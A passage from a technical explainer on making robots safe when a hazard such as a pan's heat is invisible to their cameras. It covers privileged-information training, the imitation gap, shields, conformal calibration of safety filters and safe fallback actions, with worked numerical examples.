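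A thermal camera can also work perfectly and mislead the robot because its image is out of line with the color image. Guo and colleagues align the two once, by rotating and cropping, and say that exact matching is not strictly necessary. Two cameras mounted side by side see the scene from slightly different angles, though, so such an alignment is correct at only one distance. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and aligned for objects at distance $d_0$, the heat of an object at distance $d$ appears shifted by

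$$B\left|1-\frac{d}{d_0}\right|$$

If a thermal camera is mounted 5 centimeters from a regular camera and their images are aligned for objects 1 meter away, the heat image of an object half a meter away is shifted by 2.5 centimeters. That hardly matters when the robot is choosing between two bottles, but it could make a hot handle look cool. If the cameras are 20 centimeters apart, the shift is 10 centimeters, which is enough to make one bottle's heat appear on the bottle next to it.

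More accurate alignment takes work. The usual printed calibration patterns barely show up in a thermal image, so Su and colleagues used a white plate with 84 holes in front of warmed black velvet. They still had to correct each thermal view by hand.

### Data and price

Large collections of robot recordings rarely include thermal images, so a designer has to record new ones. In Son and colleagues' experiments, success at picking the warmest of several cups rose from 30 percent with 30 demonstrations to 90 percent with 50. Guo and colleagues found that painting sensor readings onto color images achieved about the same success as using separate thermal images, with half as many demonstrations.

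Liu and colleagues reduce the amount of recording they need by creating artificial sensor data. They made 9,600 additional recordings from existing color videos by adding a word such as "hot" to the instruction and painting the object in a matching color. A model can learn what the colors mean from these recordings. But software chose the "hot" objects at random, so the model can't learn from them which things tend to get hot, or that a pan's handle is cooler than its base.

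Su and colleagues scanned 90 household objects, many of them at two temperatures, for use in simulated tasks. Thermal input raised a simulated robot's success rate from 35 to 75 percent when it had to choose between a hot or iced object and an identical one at room temperature. In the failed runs they inspected, the robot had chosen the right object but ran out of time. Temperatures in the simulation never change, however, so a robot could not learn from it that a burner heats a pan or that a hot pan melts a tray.

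Buying the sensor may be a small part of the work of adding it. Yu and colleagues used a thermal camera that they describe as low-cost, but they also needed 600 demonstrations. For touch sensors, durability also matters. *VISTA* (2026) uses a $77 soft gripper that survived more than 1,000 demanding trials, and it estimates contact from camera images instead of a touch sensor. It did better than a comparison system with tactile hardware, which stuttered, scraped and triggered protective stops.

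An added sensor can also make another one unnecessary. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), robots with touch sensors and no wrist cameras did better on contact-rich tasks than robots with wrist cameras and no touch sensors.

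## Is an extra sensor needed only during training?

Putting a thermal camera on every robot in a fleet means buying, aligning and checking each one, but the laboratory that trains the robots needs only one camera. *Privileged information* is data available during training but not when the robot is deployed. It can come from an extra sensor or, in a simulator, from the true state.

Vapnik and Vashist introduced the term in 2009 for machine learning in general. Robotics researchers later developed several versions, including a well-known 2019 method for self-driving cars called "Learning by Cheating". Most give the extra data to one of three parts of the training system:

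- a *critic*, which estimates how much reward or cost will follow an action, and whose estimates guide changes to the policy
- a *teacher* policy, which a *student* policy without the extra data then imitates
- a world model, which must predict the extra data from ordinary observations

### An informed critic

A robot needs its critic only during training, so the critic can use data that the policy never receives. Pinto and colleagues introduced this arrangement, the *asymmetric actor-critic*, in 2017 for robots that learn from images.

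Take the earlier example in which one pan in five is hot, every grasp earns 1, and grasping a hot pan brings a penalty of 10. A critic with a thermal camera can learn that a grasp is worth 1 for a cold pan and −9 for a hot one. The policy receives only the color image $o$, so training adjusts it according to the average over all the states $s$ that could lie behind that image. *Echo* (2026) writes this average as

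$$\bar Q(o,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\mid o\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for action $a$. For pans that look alike, the average value of a grasp is $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-9)=-1$. The policy learns to leave them alone, which is the best a robot can do if it cannot detect heat and has no way to test for it.

A critic without the thermal camera could also arrive at −1, but it may learn less reliably. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) examines a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The best policy available to the agent performed only 10.4 percent worse than a controller that observes everything. But a standard learner settled on a policy 35 percent worse than that best available policy, because variation from the unobserved part of the state distorted its critic's value estimates. An informed critic should make this error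 less likely, although the paper's remedy is to change how far ahead the learner looks before relying on its value estimates.

Giving the critic the state *instead of* the robot's history can cause a different error. Suppose two robots face the same hot pan, and only one remembers seeing the burner on. The one that remembers will leave the pan alone and the other will grasp it, but a critic that receives only the state must give both situations the same value. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, mention earlier proofs that such critics can bias learning.

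The critic doesn't need the complete state either. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) show that their version avoids this bias with any privileged signal that depends on the state. In their experiments, well-chosen signals worked as well as the full state or better, so a thermal camera in the laboratory could be enough.

### Predicting the thermal image

Lambrechts and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to propose using privileged information to train a model of the environment. Kim and colleagues applied a similar idea to the pan of wax. Their third world model received only RGB images, but its output had to include thermal images as well. They trained it for 10,000 iterations on reconstruction and prediction, then for another 10,000 on the failure labels.

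Using only an RGB camera, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials when its safety filter had been trained with an extra sensor, compared with 3 of 20 when the filter had been trained on RGB alone. Yet the image encoder extracted no more information about safety than before. Its normalized information score was 0.15, while the other models' RGB scores were about 0.2.

This looks like a paradox, but choosing the right action does not require knowing the temperature. In simplified form, the wax behaves like this:

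$$T_{t+1}=T_t+\Delta(a_t),\qquad \Delta(\text{lift})<\Delta(\text{hold})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in temperature that an action causes. A model that has learned the two values of $\Delta$ can rank the actions correctly with only a rough estimate of the current temperature $T_t$. Deciding *when* to lift, however, requires knowing how close the wax is to the limit.

Thermal images are much better than safety labels for learning the effect of lifting the pan. Suppose the wax warms from 60 to 66 °C, the operator lifts the pan, and the wax cools to 62 °C. Every frame is labeled "safe", so the labels contain no evidence that lifting made a difference, but the thermal images show the temperature rising and then falling.

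The results for the three filters fit this explanation. The temperatures below come from the camera's brightness scale, where the failure limit of 0.75 corresponds to 72 °C. The error counts are per 1,000 predictions on the held-out recordings.

| | RGB only | RGB, trained to predict thermal | RGB and thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts in 20 trials | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Brightness when the filter took over | 0.587 ± 0.303 | 0.522 ± 0.208 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
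| Approximate temperature | 69 ± 6 °C | 67 ± 4 °C | 71 ± 1.5 °C |
| False alarms about the present | 131 | 77 | 1 |
| False alarms 16 steps ahead | 148 | 80 | 4 |
| Missed violations 16 steps ahead | 19 | 18 | 20 |

(For the middle model, the printed table has 80 missed violations and 18 false alarms. These two numbers are probably swapped, because otherwise the recordings would contain 164 unsafe cases per 1,000 for this model and about 102 for the other two.)

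Predicting thermal images removed nearly half of the false alarms, while receiving them as input removed almost all. The model with thermal supervision still couldn't reliably detect when the wax was about to overheat. On average, it took over about four degrees earlier than the filter with both cameras, and its timing varied nearly three times as much, which in a kitchen would leave some food undercooked.

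Thermal targets may have helped by improving the model's representation of the present, its predictions of how actions change it, or both, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Kim and colleagues emphasize the effect of actions, but the drop in false alarms about the present suggests that the representation also improved somewhat. Freezing the RGB-only model's encoder and training only a new transition model with thermal targets could help distinguish between them. The team tested only one world model of each kind, so repeating the training several times would also help.

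### When the correlation breaks

A model that predicts heat from color images relies on the visual cues that accompanied heat during training. In this experiment, raising the pan always moved it away from the heat source. If the robot worked under a grill, raising the pan would heat it, but a model trained only on hot plates would presumably predict that the pan would cool. A thermal camera on the robot would at least show the temperature rising.

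The method also fails if neither the image nor the robot's actions are related to the hidden quantity. Suppose half of a set of identical-looking bottles are at 20 °C and half are at 60 °C. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 40 °C, which is wrong for every bottle. A model that represents uncertainty could predict "20 or 60" instead, but it still couldn't tell which bottles are hot.

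Even a robot with a thermal camera can learn a misleading correlation. One such robot chose milk as the hot drink and failed when the milk was cold. A robot without the camera may receive no evidence that anything has changed, so testing it with a hot pan on a shelf is even more important. The laboratory should keep its thermal camera to check the results.

### PIGDreamer

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged information throughout a world model that learns under a cost limit. It trains two world models side by side. The one the robot keeps after training receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image. The other, used only during training, receives data from the simulator, such as the robot's speed and the relative positions of hazards and the goal.

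The system computes one latent state, $s^-$, from the image alone and another, $s^*$, from the image and the simulator data. A loss term pulls the two toward each other, so $s^-$ encodes as much of the simulator data as the image allows. A decoder reconstructs the image and the simulator data from $s^*$. Huang and colleagues argue that when the image contains too little information about the simulator data, this approach is more robust than predicting that data directly from $s^-$, as the wax model does.

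The critics and the networks that predict reward and cost also use privileged information, but the policy does not. During imagined futures of 15 steps, the policy chooses each action from $s^-$, and both world models then predict the result.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and three from another simulated benchmark, Guard, where a four-legged or humanoid robot has to reach a goal among hazards. They compared it with SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information, and with other ways of using such information. These are the averages for the three Guard tasks:

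| Method | Use of privileged information | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | None | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Informed-Dreamer | The world model predicts it | 3.27 | 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | Critics, predictors and an extra exploring policy receive it | 3.38 | 4.67 |
| Distillation | A teacher receives it and a student imitates the teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 |
| PIGDreamer | World model, critics and predictors | 10.68 | 4.59 |

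PIGDreamer earned more than twice SafeDreamer's reward, with 28 percent more training time, but its average cost was slightly higher. That average exceeded the paper's stated limit of 2, mainly because of the humanoid task, where every method had a cost above 10. In the task with a four-legged robot and eight hazards, PIGDreamer raised the reward from 2.54 to 14.18 at about the same cost. On this benchmark, privileged information made the robots more capable but left the level of harm roughly unchanged.

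The Safety-Gymnasium results are harder to judge, because two tables in the paper give different figures for PIGDreamer on the same tasks. In PointButton1, for example, its cost is 2.01 in one table and 12.5 in the other. The paper also reports no improvement over SafeDreamer on that task. An agent given the privileged information directly still did no better. That test is useful to run first, since data that doesn't help a robot during operation is unlikely to help when used only during training.

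Aligning the latent states produced most of the benefit in a test that removed parts of the method. Without this alignment, informed critics and predictors improved results only slightly.

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem, from which they conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. That conclusion does not seem to follow. The theorem compares two values for a given belief $b$:

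$$\sum_s b(s)\,V^*(s)\ \ge\ V^*(b)$$

The right side of the inequality is the best value for an agent that has to act on its belief, and the left side is the best value for an agent that always sees the state. For the pans with a penalty of 10, the left side is 0.8, because an agent that sees the heat can grasp the cold pans and leave the hot ones. The right side is 0. No robot with only an RGB camera can earn the 0.8, however much information its critic had. The inequality concerns a quantity that the agent maximizes, and the agent does not maximize cost. If a robot always grasps, the expected number of burns is 0.2 per pan, whether we calculate it from the belief or average over the states.

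In these tasks, much of the privileged information describes things a camera can show, such as the positions of hazards. An image encoder can learn to infer a hazard's position from an image, but not the temperature of a dry steel pan. PIGDreamer is therefore better evidence about learning to use images well than about dangers that images don't show.

### The imitation gap

The distilled student had the lowest reward and the highest cost in the Guard tests. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between what the teacher and the student could observe. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference in behavior the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student trained purely by imitation learns the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look alike to the student:

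$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\mid o\big]$$

Suppose a teacher with a thermal camera grasps every cold pan and no hot ones. Four fifths of the pans are cold, so a student that cannot detect heat learns from these safe demonstrations to grasp any pan with probability 0.8. Out of 100 pans, it grasps 16 hot ones on average, or 0.16 hot grasps per pan, when the limit was 0.05. If it always takes the more likely action instead, it grasps all 20 hot pans.

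Weihs and colleagues give an example in which the student never sees the right behavior. An agent faces several doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. One of the others, different each time, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the rest carry a penalty of 2. A teacher that knows the good door opens it immediately and never touches the lock. With four doors, a student that imitates this teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and earns −2/3 on average, while entering the correct code would have earned 1. Further training with rewards may not correct this, because the student must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

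An informed teacher also has no reason to demonstrate how to gather information. A teacher that can read a pan's temperature will not drip water on it to check whether it is hot, so a student cannot learn that test by imitation. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies this missing exploration as the cause of the imitation gap. An informed critic avoids this problem because it evaluates what the robot tries, which may include dripping water on the pan. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses extra sensors to judge actions during training, while the policy works without them.

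People can create the same gap when they steer a robot to record demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a human expert often has much richer sensory information than the robot. An operator who has felt that a pan is warm will avoid it, but the RGB recording may not show why.

Teachers work much better when the observations nearly reveal the state. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure this by the *decodability error*:

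$$\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_s b(s)\big]$$

$\varepsilon$ is the average probability that the most likely state is wrong. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a student that samples a state from its belief and then acts as the teacher would in that state loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step relative to the teacher. For the pans, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so with a reward of 1 for each correct decision, the loss is at most 0.4, and the actual loss is 0.32. With the imperfect thermal sensor from earlier, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.06.

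In simulated walking and running tasks, Song and colleagues found that imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. Training the teacher with additional noise sometimes improved the student, so the teacher that performed best at the task was not always the best one to imitate. Good observations may also explain why such methods can work on real robots. In *PriPG-RL*, Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with guidance from a planner that had privileged information, then deployed it on a four-legged robot that had to navigate among obstacles.

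### Changing the teacher

Weihs and colleagues reduce the gap by having the student imitate the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's actions, and learn from rewards elsewhere. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) changes the teacher instead. It trains both together and lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, go further and restrict what the teacher can use. Two encoders convert the teacher's and the student's observations into a shared representation, and training makes the two results similar when they come from the same moment. A single policy learns from the teacher's encoded observations, and the student later runs that policy on its own encoded observations. The rewards must not influence the encoders, or the teacher's private information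 gets back into the representation. When the team let the rewards influence the encoders, the gap between teacher and student returned.

They tested this on four simulated tasks. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighboring cells of a grid and never needs to turn, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it. CollectHealth has more complex observations. The students succeeded this often:

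| Training | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded actions | 12% | 28% |
| Imitating the teacher's advice in situations the student reaches | 15% | 84% |
| Penalizing the teacher for actions the student cannot imitate | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 78% |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teachers, students trained with the older methods matched or came close to their teachers, so the missing information had probably held them back. In TunnelVision, a robot trained without a teacher did better than one that imitated an informed teacher.

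RAIL closes the gap by discarding whatever the student cannot observe. In another task, the teacher's observations included which of four corners was the target. A separate network used to predict the target from the shared representation was right 25.4 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. For pans that look alike, RAIL would discard the temperature in the same way. With a penalty of 10 for each hot pan, the teacher would learn to leave every pan alone, and the student could imitate it perfectly.

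## What protection remains when the danger stays hidden?

A robot with no thermal camera, no useful memory of a pan and no safe way to test it can still avoid burns by leaving the pan alone. But if it treats everything uncertain this way, it will get very little done. How much it must refuse to do depends on what its designer can rule out in advance or how many past failures the designer has recorded.

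### Shields

A *shield* is a safety filter that works from a list of possible states. It keeps track of the *belief support* $B$, the set of states that the robot's history has not ruled out, and updates it after every action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$B'=\{s' : O(o\mid s')>0\ \text{and}\ T(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \text{for some}\ s\in B\}$$

A state stays on the list if the last action could have led to it and it could have produced the new observation. Any nonzero probability counts as possible, whether it is 0.9 or 0.000001.

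The shield allows an action only if a single plan would then keep the robot safe in every state it might be in. The plan has to work for all of them because the robot does not know which state it is in, though it may respond to later observations. For example, a robot might be holding a hot pan in front of two trays that look alike, one steel and one plastic. Putting the pan on the steel tray would be safe, but the robot can't tell which tray is steel, so it has no move that is sure to be safe. If it can't hold the pan indefinitely, the shield has to stop it from picking up the pan in the first place.

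For a pan of unknown temperature, the list of possible states contains "hot" and "cold", and grasping is forbidden until something removes "hot". A color image can't remove it, because a hot pan can look the same as a cold one. A drop of water that fails to sizzle and a negative result from a thermal sensor that detects 90 percent of hot pans are also insufficient, because some hot pans produce those results too. An observation that a hot pan could never produce does remove "hot", such as a thermal reading of 30 °C from a camera whose error never exceeds 5 °C. A long enough wait also works if the model includes a maximum starting temperature and a minimum cooling rate. If the model only specifies that a hot pan has a 10 percent chance of cooling at each step, "hot" stays on the list however long the wait.

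*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) tests shields on simulated grids. In one task, an agent has to reach an exit without stepping on a trap. It doesn't know which of several cells it started in, and each move takes it one or two cells. It observes only whether it is standing on a trap, on the exit or on neither, so it can't detect a trap before stepping on it. The shield can still protect it, because the designer has supplied a map of the traps and a list of the possible moves.

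Shields take a lot of computation because a problem with $n$ states has $2^n-1$ possible belief supports, or about $4\times10^{19}$ for a grid of 65 states. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of the grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the cells just across its border that the agent could reach in one move. The agent may take an action only if every part's shield allows it.

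On a grid of 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. On one with 401 states, it took 1,605 seconds, while the conventional method had not finished after 100,000. Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. Their table supports a smaller improvement. The largest environment whose size they list has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest one the conventional method solved. (For one further environment, even the size is missing because the calculation timed out.)

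Shielded agents never broke the safety rule, while unshielded agents broke it 3,153 times on average during learning and 1,023 times afterwards. After learning, shielded agents also succeeded at the task in 95 percent of runs, compared with 40 percent for unshielded agents.

The guarantee holds only if the model includes every transition that can happen. A kitchen model might cover pans heated on the stove or in the oven but omit a pan that has just come out of a hot dishwasher. The shield could then wrongly remove "hot" from the list and allow the grasp.

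The proof for the divided shield shows that no allowed action leads to a trap, but it doesn't show that the agent will always have an allowed action. A cell just across a border counts as safe in one part, even if every move from there is risky in the next part. If an agent enters that cell, its shields could forbid every action.

### Allowing a small risk

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) shows that a shield that responds only to certainties can be too conservative for practical use. The paper's proposed shield allows an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability $\beta$. Because the designer has only estimated the sensor's error rates from a limited number of tests, the shield tracks a range of beliefs that is sure to include every belief consistent with the plausible error rates. It evaluates each action under the worst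 belief in that range.

Suppose a team has tested the imperfect thermal sensor on 100 hot and 100 cold pans, and it missed 10 of the hot ones and gave 5 false alarms. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.9 to 17.6 percent for misses and 1.6 to 11.3 percent for false alarms. If one pan in five is hot, a pan with a "cold" reading has a 1.2 to 4.7 percent chance of being hot. With $\beta=0.95$, the robot may grasp it.

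If the team had tested only 40 pans of each kind and found the same error rates, the upper end of the range would be 6.6 percent, and the robot would have to refuse. The sensor is the same in both cases, so the extra refusals result from testing it less. With only an RGB camera, the probability stays at 20 percent however much testing the team does.

The method requires known dynamics and finite lists of states and sensor outputs. The version with a proven guarantee runs only on small models. Scarbro and Mangal also tried a faster version based on sampling, but they don't prove that it is safe.

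### Learning a threshold from spilled rice

A learned world model outputs a failure probability, not a list of states that can be ruled out one by one. That probability may be far too low when the camera misses something important. *Conformal calibration* uses recorded failures to determine how much the model's predictions can be trusted, and adjusts the threshold at which the filter intervenes without changing the model.

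Kim and colleagues applied it to the 50 rice spills whose danger the RGB-only model had often underestimated. For each spill, they took the highest failure probability the model predicted for the movement that caused it. They wanted the filter to let through at most 12 percent of spill-causing movements.

Sort the 50 predictions from lowest to highest and imagine adding one from a future spill. If the new spill comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its prediction is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions. It falls below the sixth-lowest recorded prediction only if it takes one of the first six positions, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8 percent. The sixth-lowest prediction can therefore serve as the threshold. In general, with $n$ recorded failures and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest prediction, where

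$$k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down.

The filter checks each proposed movement, which lasts about a second, and the arm carries out the first half before the next check. If the model's predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold, the arm stops moving. The threshold came out at 2 percent for the RGB-only model and 24 percent for the model with touch.

The team then tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles. The policy that proposed the movements had learned to tip the bottle far enough to spill, so only the full bottles needed the filter's protection.

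| Model | Threshold | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| RGB and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Calibration brought both filters to the same spill rate, 7 of the 50 full bottles, which is close to the target. To reach that rate, the robot without touch had to refuse 82 percent of the harmless pours with empty bottles, compared with 40 percent for the robot with touch.

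A filter that can't tell full bottles from empty ones has to let both be poured equally often. If it is allowed to spill 12 percent of the full ones, it can pour only about 12 percent of the empty ones. Letting 12 percent of all pours through at random would give the same result without a camera. The RGB-only filter let 18 percent of the empty bottles be poured, which is not clearly better because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 to 32 percent.

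The filter with RGB alone also did little to make each pour safer. It reduced spills almost entirely by making the robot pour less often. If half of the bottles are full, an unfiltered robot with this policy spills on about half of its pours. With the RGB-only filter, it would make 14 pours that spill for every 18 that don't, so 44 percent of its pours would still spill, compared with 19 percent for the filter with touch.

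### What the 12 percent means

In symbols, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\hat p<\epsilon\ \big|\ \text{the movement causes a spill}\big)\le\alpha$$

where $\hat p$ is the highest predicted failure probability during the movement and $\epsilon$ is the calibrated threshold. It is conditional on a dangerous movement. If one proposed pour in eight would cause a spill, at most 1.5 percent of all proposals would end in one. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of *accepted* pours that spill, which is how a filter can meet a 12 percent target while nearly half of its pours go wrong.

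The 12 percent probability is also an average over all the sets of 50 spills that the team might have recorded. Each set produces a threshold with its own true miss rate. When the threshold is the sixth-lowest of 50 predictions, the true rate is between about 5 and 20 percent for nine sets out of ten, and above 12 percent for more than two sets in five. A company that calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every robot gets a single draw from this range. Recording more spills would narrow the range.

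A stricter target needs more failures. The rule for $k$ gives a usable threshold only if $k$ is at least 1, which means

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1$$

Eight spills are enough for a target of 12 percent, but a target of 1 percent needs at least 99 and a target of 0.1 percent needs at least 999. With only the minimum number of failures, the threshold is the lowest prediction in the set, so one odd spill can make the filter refuse nearly everything. With fewer, the filter can guarantee the target only by refusing everything. A laboratory can spill rice 999 times, but it can't collect 999 cases of children being burned. For some dangers, staged failures with dummies or simulations may be the only option, and they have to resemble the real ones closely. For overheated pans, the laboratory would also need a thermal camera to identify the failures.

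This argument assumes that new spills come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) study a similar monitor, which raises an alarm when a robot's vision fails. If conditions change, the bound on missed failures rises by the total variation distance between the failures in the calibration set and those in use. If that distance is 0.3, a 12 percent limit becomes 42 percent. They note that the distance has no tight bound without further assumptions, so a designer usually won't know how much weaker the guarantee has become.

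Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new control policy can cause this even if the world stays the same, because it brings the robot into different situations. If the rice robot learned to pour faster, it would need to be recalibrated on new spills. Their own method is less sensitive to a policy change, since the probability that a sensor misreads a hot pan doesn't depend on how often the robot encounters one. But a new set of pans with polished bottoms would change that probability.

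Some filters recalibrate as they run. The one in *When World Models Lie* uses *adaptive conformal inference*, which widens a range of possible latent states when the model's recent predictions have been wrong. The filter then acts on the lowest safety value in that range. It can't respond to heat that doesn't change the image, as with the vehicle on the hot plate.

### The least a filter must refuse

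Two filters with the same calibrated miss rate can differ greatly in how many actions they refuse, as the rice experiment shows. Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this difference is due to the latent state a filter uses. They take recorded actions, label each as safe or a hazard, and group those with similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

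If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse every cell with $b_j\ge1$, including the $a_j$ safe actions in each. It therefore refuses at least the share $D_0$ of all safe actions. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches this minimum.

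The overlap measure is strict. If 20 of 100 pans that look alike are hot, an RGB camera puts all 100 in one cell, and the overlap is 100 percent. An imperfect thermal sensor divides them into a "hot" and a "cold" cell, but it puts 2 hot pans in the "cold" cell and 4 cold pans in the "hot" one. Both cells are still mixed, so the overlap is still 100 percent. A designer who looked only at this number would see no reason to buy the sensor, even though it makes a large difference once a small risk is acceptable.

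Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three filter designs in their simulated maze, where a ball must avoid walls and a block that only the camera shows. They calibrated all the filters to accept 2 percent of hazards. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the ball reached its goal, excluding those in which the block made the goal unreachable.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
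|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The separate encoder had less than half the overlap of the other two designs, and its filter refused about half as many safe actions. With it, the ball reached its goal as often as with no filter at all. Without a filter, 48 percent of episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7 percent with the separate encoder. (The other two filters had even fewer collisions, but mostly because they stopped the ball before it got anywhere.)

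The filter on the finished world model met its 2 percent target overall, but the column for block hazards shows that it let through 15 percent of them. The model had kept almost no information about the block. Most hazards in the maze were walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position, so its good record with walls hid its failures with the block. A kitchen robot calibrated on a mixture of visible spills and invisible burns could likewise meet its overall target while missing too many of the burns. Calibrating separately for each kind of danger would fix this, but a 2 percent target would then require at least 49 recorded failures of each kind.

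The separate encoder worked here because the block was in the image. It could not have detected a danger that the image did not show, such as the heat of a dry steel pan.

How often a classifier refuses safe actions also depends on how easily it can use the information it receives. When the team gave the same small classifier the true position of everything in the maze, it refused 26 percent of safe actions, compared with 16 percent when it used the safety encoder. The true state contains everything the encoder could have extracted, so the classifier must have made poorer use of that information.

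The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many divisions of the latent state, it fell to 37 percent for the separate encoder and to about 85 percent for the finished world model. If each cell contained only one action, it would be zero for every design. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing designs at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how much a trained filter will refuse. The filter on the finished world model refused 30 percent of safe actions despite an overlap of 96 percent, because it can make different decisions within a cell and may accept a few hazards.

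All these results come from one simulated maze and one type of world model. The recorded actions were random, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

### Is it safe to stop?

A refusal protects people only if the robot's fallback action is safe. For the rice, the fallback is to hold the arm still, which works well because a bottle that hasn't started to spill is unlikely to start if the arm doesn't tilt it further. In the wax experiment, holding still causes the accident. The policy that the filter had to correct held the pan over the hot plate, so a filter that froze the arm whenever safety was uncertain would have overheated the wax every time. The RGB-only filter did nearly the same, because its learned fallback usually left the pan on the heat.

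The guarantee for the maze filter explicitly assumes that braking brings the ball into a set of states where it can stay without harm. The team counted an action as a hazard if the ball would hit something while braking afterwards. In all 2,500 braking maneuvers they checked, the ball came to rest and made no later contact. Unlike the ball, which is safe wherever it stops, a pan may still be unsafe after it stops moving.

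Sinha and colleagues define a *recovery set* as a set of safe states where a robot that has lost part of its information can remain forever by following a policy that uses only the measurements it can still trust. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set, because it doesn't need a camera to avoid obstacles while it sits with its motors off. But landing immediately when the camera fails could put the drone on a busy road.

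Their controller therefore plans for the failure in advance. Before each move, it checks that the drone could still reach a recovery set without its camera. In a simulation where the drone had to cross a road, it kept a landing place on the near side within reach and slowed down. It crossed only once it had found a plan that would take it to a landing place on the far side. A drone that began looking for a landing place only after its vision had failed came down on the road. (The simulation gave the controller a perfect alarm, so it tested the planning but not the detection of failures.)

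The drone starts with working vision and loses it, whereas a robot with only an RGB camera never measures the wax's temperature. The robot's recovery policy therefore has to work from every temperature the wax might have when the robot takes over. Lifting the pan off the hot plate works if the wax is still below its limit and doesn't heat up much more in the air. If the robot can't time the heating from a known starting temperature, the wax may already be too hot, and the only safe decision is not to take over the pan.

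The right fallback can also depend on what is hidden. If a pan sits between a hot plate and a grill and the robot doesn't know which one is on, lifting the pan helps if it's the hot plate but makes things worse if it's the grill. Sliding the pan out sideways is safe either way.
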